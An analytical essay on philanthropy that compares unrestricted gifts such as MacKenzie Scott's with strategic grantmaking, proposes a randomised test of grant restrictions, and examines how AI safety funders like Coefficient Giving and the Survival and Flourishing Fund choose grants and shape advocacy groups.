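The Center also used comparison charities, but it followed them from 2020 to 2023 and followed each recipient from the year before its gift, so the periods didn't always match. Walsh's groups cover the same years, and their finances had moved in parallel before the gifts, which makes the comparison more reliable. However, Scott's team also looked for strong leadership and evidence of results, which tax returns don't record. If the charities it chose were about to grow faster anyway, Walsh's estimate of the gifts' effect would include some of that growth.

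Within two years, recipients had increased their spending by a total of 106 percent of the average gift. About a quarter of the increase went on grants to other organisations and individuals. Charities that had mainly provided services themselves more than doubled the share of their spending that went on grants, from about 2 percent. Walsh infers that these charities had reached a size at which passing money on did more good than expanding their own work. That is possible, but a charity with a one-off gift may also prefer to make grants because ending them is easier than dismissing staff.

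Pay rose as well. Two years after the gift, the highest-paid employee earned $20,900 (9 percent) more than expected from the comparison. The next four earned an average of $13,100 (nearly 14 percent) more, and other employees earned $2,700 (about 6 percent) more. The last estimate is not robust, since it falls to $800 when Walsh gives more weight to small charities.

Walsh estimates that raises for the top five people will eventually absorb 23 cents of every dollar from the gift and the new contributions that followed it, and treats this as a possible sign that managers used some of the money to benefit themselves. The estimate assumes the raises are permanent. If they lasted ten years, the figure would be roughly 8 cents. Walsh acknowledges that higher pay might have improved the charities' work or helped them keep good staff, neither of which the study measures. Nearly 40 percent of the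 leaders in the Center's survey said the gift made them plan to stay longer. But *Unrestricted Cash Windfalls and Nonprofit Operating Outcomes* (Yonce 2023), a doctoral dissertation on American nonprofits, found that chief executives were more likely to leave after a windfall.

### Lost donors and the financial cliff

Di Mento (2022) reported in *MacKenzie Scott seems to be really good at philanthropy* that when Scott began giving, many people feared that other donors would withdraw and that small charities would be overwhelmed. A year later, more than three-quarters of the funders the Center interviewed for its second report still doubted that nonprofits could manage such large gifts, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. In the final survey, 81 percent of recipients reported no challenges in using or receiving the money, and 2 percent reported a major one.

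Most recipients don't seem to have lost donors overall. Half said the gift had made fundraising easier, 13 percent said harder, and 7 percent said a funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott. Some other funders probably left quietly without being noticed, since 16 percent of foundation leaders said a Scott gift would make them less likely to support a charity.

Walsh's results are more favourable on average. Recipients attracted new contributions worth 64 percent of the gift within two years. The increase in government grants was statistically clear, but the increase in private donations could have been due to chance. But among recipients that mainly give grants to others, private donations two years later were below the expected level by 20 cents a year for every dollar of the average gift.

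Yonce studied unrestricted windfalls in general and found that contributions tended to fall afterward, even though the charities kept up their fundraising. This need not conflict with the finding that Scott's recipients raised more money. Scott's choice of a charity works as a public endorsement, and 61 percent of recipients in the Center's survey had used it to show other funders that they were credible. An anonymous bequest has no such effect. Yonce's result may also partly reflect ordinary variation, because donations often return to a more normal level after an unusually good year. In either case, the extra money that Scott's recipients raised is probably due more to her endorsement than to the absence of restrictions.

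The other fear was of a financial cliff, in which a charity uses a large gift to expand and then can't cover the continuing costs. Foundation leaders named this more often than any other drawback of Scott's approach, with 62 percent choosing it. Only 7 percent of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering these costs, though another 21 percent expected some and 12 percent weren't sure.

Smith Arrillaga and colleagues take this as evidence that the fear was largely misplaced, but it is too early to say, because by mid-2024 even the charities that received their gifts in 2020 had typically spent only 60 percent of the money. Walsh's figures show when the difficulty might come. Each number below is a percentage of the average gift, and the last column is the gift plus new contributions minus new spending.

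| Time since gift | New contributions that year | New spending that year | Left at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of gift | 13 | 21 | 92 |
| One year later | 25 | 35 | 82 |
| Two years later | 26 | 50 | 58 |

If contributions and spending stayed at the levels in the last row, recipients would use up another 24 percent of the gift each year and run out in the fifth year after receiving it. Walsh reaches the same conclusion. Charities in this sample would run out between 2025 and 2027, after the data in both studies end. Some will raise more money or cut back gradually, so the projection doesn't show that a financial cliff is coming, but neither study has followed charities long enough to rule one out.

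The Center found that recipients had much larger reserves, which seems to conflict with Walsh's finding of no clear change in spending relative to liquid assets, such as bank deposits and listed shares. But Walsh's measure is very noisy, because the ratio becomes enormous when a charity has almost no liquid assets. The flows in the table imply that more than half of the gift's value was still unspent after two years, which fits the Center's finding better. A charity that saves 58 percent of a year's revenue has about seven months of income in reserve.

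### What changed besides the restrictions

If Scott had given the same charities $5 million each but restricted the money to their existing programmes, they would still have hired people, served more clients and mentioned her in their next appeal to donors. They might have built smaller reserves and felt less trusted. To measure the effect of the freedom itself, a researcher would have to compare the actual recipients with similar charities that received restricted grants of the same size. Comparing them with charities that got nothing can't isolate that effect.

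The gifts were unusual in other ways. They arrived all at once, without an application or a fundraising campaign, and with no deadline for spending them. Many came during a pandemic, when demand for services was high. Scott's team chose charities with stable finances, good records and experienced leaders. A weak or new charity might use the same money less effectively, or might need it more.

One test in Walsh's study comes closer to measuring the effect of restrictions. Advocates of unrestricted money often describe a "starvation cycle", in which funders refuse to pay for overheads, so charities spend too little on management, technology and buildings. If restrictions had caused that problem, a large unrestricted gift should have led charities to spend a larger share of their budgets on overheads. The share rose by 0.75 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no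 change, and the data make a rise of more than about 2 points unlikely. The change also didn't differ clearly between charities that had depended heavily on restricted money and those that hadn't.

That is evidence against the strongest claims about starvation, at least for charities like these. They seem to have expanded roughly in proportion, which suggests they were already spending about the right share on overheads. But Scott had selected for financial stability, so the charities with the worst overhead problems were probably missing. Walsh also had to assume that all government grants are restricted. Restrictions might also do harm in ways that don't affect overheads. A charity could keep the same overhead share while moving money from a programme its funders liked to one its clients needed, and tax returns would not show the change.

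### The same standard for strategic philanthropy

The evidence for strategic philanthropy has the same gaps. Brest conceded in 2015 that an experiment to test the approach would be difficult to design, and his best examples show why.

The Edna McConnell Clark Foundation helped organisations for disadvantaged young people to grow. It supported their business plans and expected them to collect increasingly rigorous evidence, ideally ending with randomised trials. A ten-year retrospective called its contributions "decisive" in making grantees stronger, larger and more effective. But the foundation chose promising organisations and gave them money and technical help along with the planning, so the retrospective, like the studies of Scott's gifts, can't isolate the effect of the funder's approach. Even a trial showing that a mentoring programme helps teenagers can't show whether the funder's insistence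 on a business plan contributed.

Another example is Strive, the schools network in Cincinnati. Brest reports that 89 percent of its indicators were improving in 2012–13, up from 68 percent three years earlier, and that fourth-grade reading had risen by 16 points. These are results for children, and most studies of unrestricted grants have nothing comparable. However, he does not compare Cincinnati with similar cities, so some of the improvement might have happened without the network.

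RAND's evaluation of the Gates Foundation's teacher programme had comparison schools, but it tested one plan rather than strategic philanthropy as a method. To test the method, the foundation would have had to give other districts the same money and let them decide how to improve their schools.

Neither approach has been shown to produce better results than the other. The administrative work they require is easier to compare. If a project grant takes a charity 23 more hours to administer, the funder should have some reason to think the restriction is worth that time. A poor match between the funder's goals and the charity's is a good reason, and a stronger one than a general belief in planning, since a charity with unrestricted money can plan too.

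### A fair test

Donors' differing goals, which worried Brest, are a serious obstacle to testing philanthropy as a whole, but a foundation with one measurable goal could avoid this problem. Suppose it wants to help unemployed people into lasting work. It invites job-training charities to apply, asks each for both a specific project and a plan for the whole organisation, and selects 400 it would be happy to fund either way.

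A lottery then decides whether each charity's grant is $50,000 or $200,000 a year, whether the foundation guarantees it for four years or renews it annually, and whether the charity must spend it on the project or may spend it on anything. This makes eight kinds of grant, with 50 charities receiving each. Because the lottery assigns the grants at random, the groups should be alike in leadership, reputation and everything else a foundation might notice.

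The foundation would have to keep the grants' other features the same. It would pay the full overheads of project grants, so that charities with restricted grants did not also have less money. Every charity would write the same short report and get the same help from staff, and the foundation would not publicise the larger grants. It would also have to set aside four years of funding for every charity and end an annual grant only for serious failure. If it dropped many charities after a year, the test could not separate the effect of a guarantee from the effect of more money.

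Researchers would mainly measure how many of each charity's trainees were in work a year later, using government wage records. They would include all trainees, even those outside the funded project, because unrestricted grants are meant to let a charity spend the money elsewhere if it finds a better use. They would also adjust for trainees' earlier earnings, so that a charity couldn't improve its score by turning away the people who most needed help.

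A study of 400 charities could answer some of the questions. Suppose a charity's share of trainees in work typically differs from the average by about 15 percentage points. To measure the overall effect of restrictions, researchers would compare 200 charities with 200 others, and would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of about 4 points. If they also used each charity's results from previous years, and those predicted later results well, they might detect a difference of 2.5 points.

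The interaction that Huang and colleagues found is harder to test. Researchers testing whether restrictions matter for large, guaranteed grants in particular would have only 50 charities on each side. They could detect a difference only if it were at least about 8 points, or 5 with the earlier results. A foundation that cared most about that question would do better to give all 400 charities $200,000 a year for four years and use the lottery only to decide which grants are restricted.

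The eight-way version would cost about $200 million in grants and the simpler one $320 million. Either amount is large for most foundations, but $200 million is about 1 percent of what Scott had given by early 2025, and nearly all of it would go to charities the foundation wanted to fund anyway. Several foundations with the same goal could share the cost.

The same lottery could test part of strategic philanthropy. Half the charities with project grants could carry out their own project, and the other half could follow a plan written by the foundation's staff. All of them would have restricted money, so any difference in results would come from who chose the means.

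An experiment like this suits charities that provide a similar service to many people. It couldn't settle who had the right to choose the NAACP's priorities. It would also help little with advocacy, where a few groups work on the same law and either all succeed or all fail. Funders of advocacy will probably have to choose between restricted and unrestricted grants without such evidence.

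## How the main AI safety funders choose and shape grants, 2015 to 2026

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Its funders have even less evidence to guide them than funders of advocacy, because their greatest success would be preventing a catastrophe. The field also has few large donors, so how one of them chooses grants can determine which organisations exist.

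### Where the money comes from

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide for prospective grantmakers from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the organisation the guide mostly describes. In Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety work reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

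The table gives rough estimates of what the best-known funders spend on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
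| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Coefficient's figure for 2025 is higher here than in its own account, probably because it covers more kinds of AI grant. Some money may also appear twice where one funder gives through another. On these numbers, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025 and would supply a little over half in 2026. Its share is falling mainly because of Longview, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. But Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so its influence is greater than its share of the money.

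Most of the money Coefficient gives away comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They helped found Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient finds and recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff, pays for most of them. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that Coefficient had also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes.

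Tuna has gradually left more of the decisions to Coefficient's staff. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of the organisation, called a grant "recommended" if he and Tuna had both approved it. A typical AI grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tuna told her interviewer that for years she cared most about global health and didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI, but she trusted the people closest to the work. Trust-based funders make much the same argument about grantees, although Tuna is trusting her own advisers.

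### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when the risks seemed speculative to most people. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why a funder might pay for such work. He was willing to support projects that were more than 90 percent likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does, and cited the crop research behind the Green Revolution and the early work on the contraceptive pill as examples.

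Brest defended the climate campaign's long odds in the same way, but he also wanted an evidence-based plan. Karnofsky thought requiring strong evidence would rule out the neglected ideas most likely to become hits. He didn't expect to be able to justify every grant fully in writing. He also refused to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, because some of the people whose advice he valued most were his friends, and he shared a house with people with similar interests. His safeguards were to disclose such connections to whoever made the decision and to look hard for the best arguments against a grant.

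This is an honest account of a real trade-off. But a funder's judgment is already hard to check when its grants have a low chance of success, and this way of working makes it harder. The reasons for a grant may not be public, and the people best placed to object may be friends of the grantee.

One apparent hit is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Coefficient made its first grant to the programme, of $250,000, in 2019, when MATS was a side project by some students. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in the field. Some of them would have done so anyway, but the programme has still grown a lot from a small grant.

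Hits can also do harm. In many fields a failed grant only wastes money, but a grant in AI could help someone build a dangerous system sooner. A reader of a later post by a Coefficient director wrote that Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. People disagree about that grant, but OpenAI did not fail in the ordinary sense. Karnofsky did advise funders to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best.

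Coefficient's general standard, according to 80,000 Hours, is that each grant dollar should do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For AI safety, though, grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar grants. They use calculations for smaller questions, such as the chance that a bill will pass. That seems sensible, because anyone could learn little from an expected-return figure for preventing a catastrophe.

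### Proposals, renewals and new organisations

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who posts online as lukeprog, divided its AI grants into three kinds in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026): proposals that applicants bring, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations that Coefficient helps to create.

Coefficient often changes a proposal before funding it. A grantmaker may ask for a budget that expands one part of the work and shrinks another, suggest a new staff position, or make half the money depend on reaching a milestone. Grantmakers sometimes suggest a whole programme. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, would be good at running a fellowship in practical policy skills. Its leaders had already considered the idea, and they decided to go ahead because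 of Hazell's advice and a grant. This is hardly pressure, but a group that depends on Coefficient will find such advice harder to ignore than the same suggestion from a friend.

When Coefficient renews grants, it tries to make its best grantees much bigger. It encourages them to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. Grants this large could produce the financial cliff that funders feared from MacKenzie Scott's gifts. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and if Coefficient didn't renew the grant, few other funders could pay for an organisation of that size.

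Creating an organisation takes the most staff time per dollar, because Coefficient has to find a founder and help them start quickly. Muehlhauser had dozens of projects in mind, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors. As he came to expect powerful AI sooner, his team moved towards this kind of active grantmaking and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff.

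That choice makes it harder to find other people's ideas, since an open call is one way to do so. Susan Berresford feared the same problem when funders design everything themselves. Muehlhauser said he would rather have had enough staff to do both.

Muehlhauser also reported "strong success" with active grantmaking, but several readers wanted to see the evidence. Aaron Scher wrote that whether it works is the main question for anyone thinking of becoming a grantmaker, and that he had seen nothing to justify confidence. Another reader, who had helped start new projects, thought founding one organisation yourself was usually better than persuading others to found two, because a vision is hard to pass on and the people who could carry it out are usually busy with equally useful work. Muehlhauser partly answered these doubts by saying that much of the success so far had come from founders outside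 his team's usual circles. Even if those founders do well, an outsider judging the approach would need to know what they would have done without Coefficient, and how many of its other attempts failed.

### Project Tailwind and Resolution

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began publicly recruiting founders for ambitious AI safety organisations through *About Project Tailwind*. It is also paying for talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

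Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three grant sizes. A founder with an early idea can get $200,000 to $2 million, usually for 9 to 18 months of research or planning. A team ready to launch can get $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months. An exceptional founding team or an established organisation can get $20 million to $200 million or more. Founders whose work is going well may apply for the next size before the first grant ends, perhaps after three months.

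Coefficient publishes a list of organisations it would like to see but welcomes other ideas. It expects the best founders to have strong opinions about how to reduce the risks from AI. But it automatically rejects any proposal that isn't directly about catastrophic risks from AI. Founders therefore have a lot of choice about how to reduce those risks, but almost none about the goal. They also have to persuade the staff who wrote the list, so an applicant who isn't sure what to propose would be wise to start with it.

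The largest of these bets so far came before Tailwind. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The next month it announced $160 million from Coefficient, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2024. By comparison, an alignment research programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute had raised £27 million in total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

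Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

These conditions tie the extra money to growth, not to proving a theorem or reaching some measure of safety. That is reasonable, since nobody knows in advance what a good result will look like. A hiring condition also protects Coefficient if Resolution can't find enough good researchers, but it gives Resolution a reason to grow even if a small team would do better work. The base grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to fund other people's research.

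### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, or SFF, spreads its judgment more widely. Almost all its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to create Skype. Instead of employing permanent grantmakers to choose the grants, it recruits a panel of "recommenders" for each round and combines their opinions by a method it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with twelve recommenders. It works roughly like this:

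1. Applicants ask for a speculation grant, a quick award from one of a group of trusted individuals. Getting one guarantees a place in the main round.
2. Each recommender studies the applications and draws a curve for each one they want to fund, showing how much good every further dollar would do. They discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them allocate the next dollar.
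4. Software hands out the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, who passes it to the applicant they value most at that point. The values then fall as the money arrives.
5. Tallinn looks at the result and can change the final amounts.

Suppose a funder has two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and $500,000 to give out in steps of $100,000. The funder values Ana's first four steps at 10, 8, 6 and 4, and Ben's first three at 7, 5 and 3. The next table shows how much Ana and Ben value each successive $100,000 for three applicants.

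| | Monitoring lab | Policy group | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 7, 3, 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 9, 6, 2 | 7, 4, 1 |

The software then allocates the money as follows.

| Step | Who allocates it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (10) | Monitoring lab (10) |
| 2 | Ana (8) | Monitoring lab (8) |
| 3 | Ben (7) | Policy group (9) |
| 4 | Ana (6) | Monitoring lab (6) |
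| 5 | Ben (5) | Theory group (7) |

The lab ends up with $300,000 and the other two with $100,000 each. At step 4 Ana wanted to give the policy group its first $100,000, which she valued at 7, but Ben had already done so. She valued a second $100,000 for the group at only 3, so she chose the lab again.

The theory group gets money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two sets of values, the lab would still have received $300,000, but the policy group would have received $200,000 and the theory group nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends this difference. Its *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) explains that the system generally favours work that at least one recommender is excited about over work that everybody likes.

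Real rounds show the same effect. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group, was due $1,607,000. The six recommenders on the main panel accounted for $46,000 of it, and three on a panel concerned with freedom for the rest. SFF does give the average view some weight through an artificial recommender, which uses the mean of everyone's curves and directed about a tenth of that year's $34.3 million.

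Tallinn keeps a good deal of control. He decides how far to defer to each recommender during the process rather than beforehand, which is why the freedom panel directed nearly $14 million when SFF had expected it to direct $2 million to $4 million. He also publishes his priorities. In 2024 SFF ran a round for hardware that could help enforce rules on AI, and in 2026 it added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

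A panel that meets once a year is less suited to shaping grantees. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that a foundation can attach conditions to a grant, or promise support in advance to someone who might start a new project. A temporary recommender can do neither with much authority. SFF has tried to fill part of this gap with a committee, set up in 2024, that makes grants without waiting for applications.

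The process is also slow. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round complained of buggy software, roughly 200 applications and a five-month wait between the deadline and the decisions. SFF replied that its speculation grants exist to get money out sooner and that its speculators had approved more than $8 million in these grants in April and May.

Manifund is faster because it doesn't need a panel to agree, and it can complete a grant in days. It uses regranting, in which a donor gives individuals their own budgets and each decides alone what to fund. Manifund publishes its grants, and in 2025 it made 234, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient made a similar number of public AI grants, averaging nearly $1.8 million. A regrantor can risk a small sum on an unknown person but can't found anything the size of Resolution.

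Another platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026 and adapts the S-process for several donors. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), applicants have to answer only four questions, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. The first round was to distribute about $20 million. The platform's first backers included Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were already funding AI safety, so it adds more evaluators than new funders.

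### Scott Alexander's question

Muehlhauser wrote his May 2026 post to recruit grantmakers. He estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as an SFF recommender, didn't see why. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's temporary recommenders work for a month or two and give millions to groups like these because they seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard for part-timers, SFF is doing harm and should stop.

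Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good group might still be short of money. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient, whose money is the easiest to get. Its extra spending might do some good, but less than Coefficient requires. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it might still be in Coefficient's queue. He added that most of the new staff time on his team would go to strategy and creating organisations, which takes far more work than responding to applications.

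This answers the dilemma about SFF, because its grants can do good and still fall below Coefficient's standard. Neither funder is necessarily making a mistake. SFF is also too small to settle the matter alone. In 2025 it recommended about $2.75 million in total for four of Alexander's five groups.

The answer is weaker as a defence of unspent money. Two of Muehlhauser's four reasons are shortages of staff time, and Alexander was suggesting a way to use less of it. A high standard justifies waiting only if a better grant will come along soon enough. If Coefficient can find a grant that does twice as much good by waiting a year, the wait is worthwhile unless the delay halves the grant's value. But Coefficient itself argues that money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

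Coefficient's practice has since moved towards Alexander's position. By September it had shortened its investigations and required fewer approvals. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it agreed to give him $10 million for an institute. It still rejects many good proposals, and its leaders still describe staff time as their main constraint.

### Who makes the four decisions

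Coefficient and its donors set the goal of its AI grants. Tallinn sets the goal at SFF but lets recommenders with different outlooks interpret it. Manifund leaves much of the choice to whoever holds a budget. None of the three lets grantees decide the overall purpose of the money.

The funders differ more over means. SFF and Manifund mostly choose among other people's plans. Coefficient does this too, but when it creates an organisation, it makes the largest choice about means before the grantee exists. Someone who accepts money to build a scorecard of AI companies may have complete freedom over how to do it, but Coefficient has already decided that the field needs a scorecard more than other things.

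Coefficient's grant terms mostly fit this picture of early influence and later freedom. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, a copy of the funder's own record, shows $1.25 million over two years that the centre could spend on any of its work. Longterm Wiki also lists more than $9.4 million in general support for Redwood. But its *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* records $161,280 for monthly events at which people work on small research projects, and its *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (Barrett and Viteri)* records $153,820 for research by one professor and one student.

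Coefficient has made thousands of grants across all its causes, so a handful can't show what is typical, but these few grants follow Brest's rule. Coefficient gives up little control by making an unrestricted grant to the Alignment Research Center, which exists to work on the funder's problem. Stanford does many other things, so Coefficient tied its money there to two people. SFF describes all the grants on its 2025 list as general support, although for large institutions it often names the team or programme that should receive the money.

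SFF attaches a different condition. More than a quarter of its 2025 total was in pledges to match other donors' gifts. These pledges don't restrict the work, but they push grantees to find more funders.

Coefficient has most influence when a grant ends, because its own staff judge the results and decide on renewal. An SFF grantee faces a partly new panel each time, so the outcome is less predictable, but no one grantmaker's opinion is final. A group with several funders isn't necessarily much safer, because some may give little. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters of a research nonprofit. SFF's recommendation for FAR.AI in 2025 was $919,000, about 3 percent of $30 million, and most of that was a matching pledge. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has results, but Coefficient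 is its only funder for now.

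## Who decides what AI safety advocates do, 2023 to 2026

AI safety advocates depend on the same few funders as AI safety researchers, and they usually have less to show when a grant comes up for renewal. A dominant funder never has to tell them what to campaign for. It can direct their work in four other ways:

1. choosing which existing groups to keep funding;
2. creating new groups to do work it thinks is missing;
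3. leaving some kinds of work unfunded;
4. making grantees cautious in advance, because they try to guess what would cost them the next grant.

Funders openly describe the first two, and the third is partly on record. The fourth is the hardest to document because advocates don't announce the campaigns they decide not to run.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) drafted AI safety legislation and lobbied Congress to pass it. Thomas Larsen and Jason Green-Lowe, its director, started it in 2023. It ran out of money in 2025 after Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview and several other funders turned it down. Green-Lowe set out his complaints about the funders in a series of posts, which he summarised in *An Activist View of AI Governance*.

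Green-Lowe's first argument was that funders were paying for the wrong kind of work. By his estimate, American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post, puts the ratio at about 3.6 to one. He thought the field already had a dozen good policy ideas but almost nobody to turn them into bills or persuade legislators to vote for them. He blamed the grantmakers' backgrounds. By his count, the funders employed four people with a research background for every political advocate.

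The ratio is plausible, but it can't show how many advocates the field should have. That depends on what one more advocate would achieve compared with one more researcher. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, gives an example of research that led to a law. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a 1991 report on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would fall into the wrong hands. The researchers presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president arranged. The senators introduced a bill the same year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Open Philanthropy picked this success with hindsight, but it shows how policy research can lead to results. It also supports part of Green-Lowe's argument, since the report mattered because somebody presented it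 to two senators.

A bias towards research doesn't explain CAIP's own case very well. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy mentioned several advocacy groups "doing great work" and a shortage of donors for them. Longview and an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) told CAIP they had better options in AI policy. Some of those may have been research groups, but CAIP seems to have lost at least partly to other advocates.

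### Written criteria and targets

Green-Lowe's second complaint was that funders had no formal criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness. But it weighed them "holistically", and its email to CAIP contained no scores. In the email, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas, doubted its "political aptitudes", and said the group fell short of an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations. These nonprofits can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible.

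Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved those with a high enough average, but each manager applied their own principles. One of them told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had "formalized grantmaking criteria".

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 western counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored what could not be counted, and everyone could see the results. Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to publish similar weighted criteria, score every application, and explain in writing whenever they overruled the score. He estimated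 that this would cost Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, or about half a percent of what it gave to AI governance.

Green-Lowe was asking for a fairly strict form of strategic philanthropy. He also wanted targets, such as how many bills CAIP should have influenced for $2 million and how many meetings it should have held with congressional staff. He wrote that if he had known what donors expected in 2023, he might have refused the money or changed CAIP's work to meet their goals. Published targets would therefore give funders more control over what advocates do, though advocates could at least see the targets and argue about them.

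Lobbying is harder to score than housing. One grantmaker worried that if funders counted meetings, groups would arrange hundreds of them with unimportant staff. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants don't become dirtier because they know what is on a food inspector's checklist. But unlike the safety of a clean kitchen, the value of a meeting with a senator's staff depends on what the group's opponents do next.

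Open Philanthropy judged CAIP's skill instead of counting its activities, which is roughly what Teles and Schmitt recommend. This case shows a weakness of that approach, because an applicant can't learn from a doubt about its "political aptitudes" or rebut it without an example. A funder can rely on judgment and still describe two or three occasions when it thought the applicant lacked the skill.

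One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing all grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later concluded that such estimates were too difficult to do properly. Green-Lowe replied that if funders couldn't make even a rough estimate, they should give priority to every plausible group in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. This doesn't follow, because if nobody can tell within a factor of ten what an advocacy group achieves, it is also hard to know whether advocacy as a whole beats research.

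The same difficulty affects CAIP's defence. One donor told Green-Lowe that it considered how much good a group's laws would do and how close they had come to passing. He answered that CAIP's laws were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good. A 1 percent chance of preventing 1,000 micro-dooms is worth as much as a 20 percent chance of preventing 50. But few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.2 percent chance, and if the true figure is 0.2 percent, the ambitious law is worth only a fifth as much as the modest one.

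### What eight refusals are worth

A commenter on one of Green-Lowe's posts listed eight funders that had declined to fund CAIP and took this as a warning. Funders often know things that outsiders don't, such as whether a group has offended people in Congress or is getting in the way of better groups. They also have good reasons to keep such criticism private. An outside donor who gives after everyone else has declined is probably funding a group with a problem the others noticed.

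The eight refusals are stronger evidence that CAIP is weak if the funders reached their conclusions separately. Suppose each funder turns down 90 percent of weak groups and 60 percent of good ones, and an outsider starts out thinking CAIP is equally likely to be weak or good. After eight independent refusals, the outsider should be about 96 percent sure that it is weak. If all eight funders relied on the same person's opinion, the refusals count as only one, and the outsider should be 60 percent sure.

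The funders who refused CAIP probably did not decide independently. One SFF recommender reported "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". According to CAIP, one funder had heard from third parties that the group was not a valuable opportunity. The shared opinion could still have been right, since people in Washington were better placed than most grantmakers to judge a lobbying group. But the number of refusals makes that opinion look better supported than it was.

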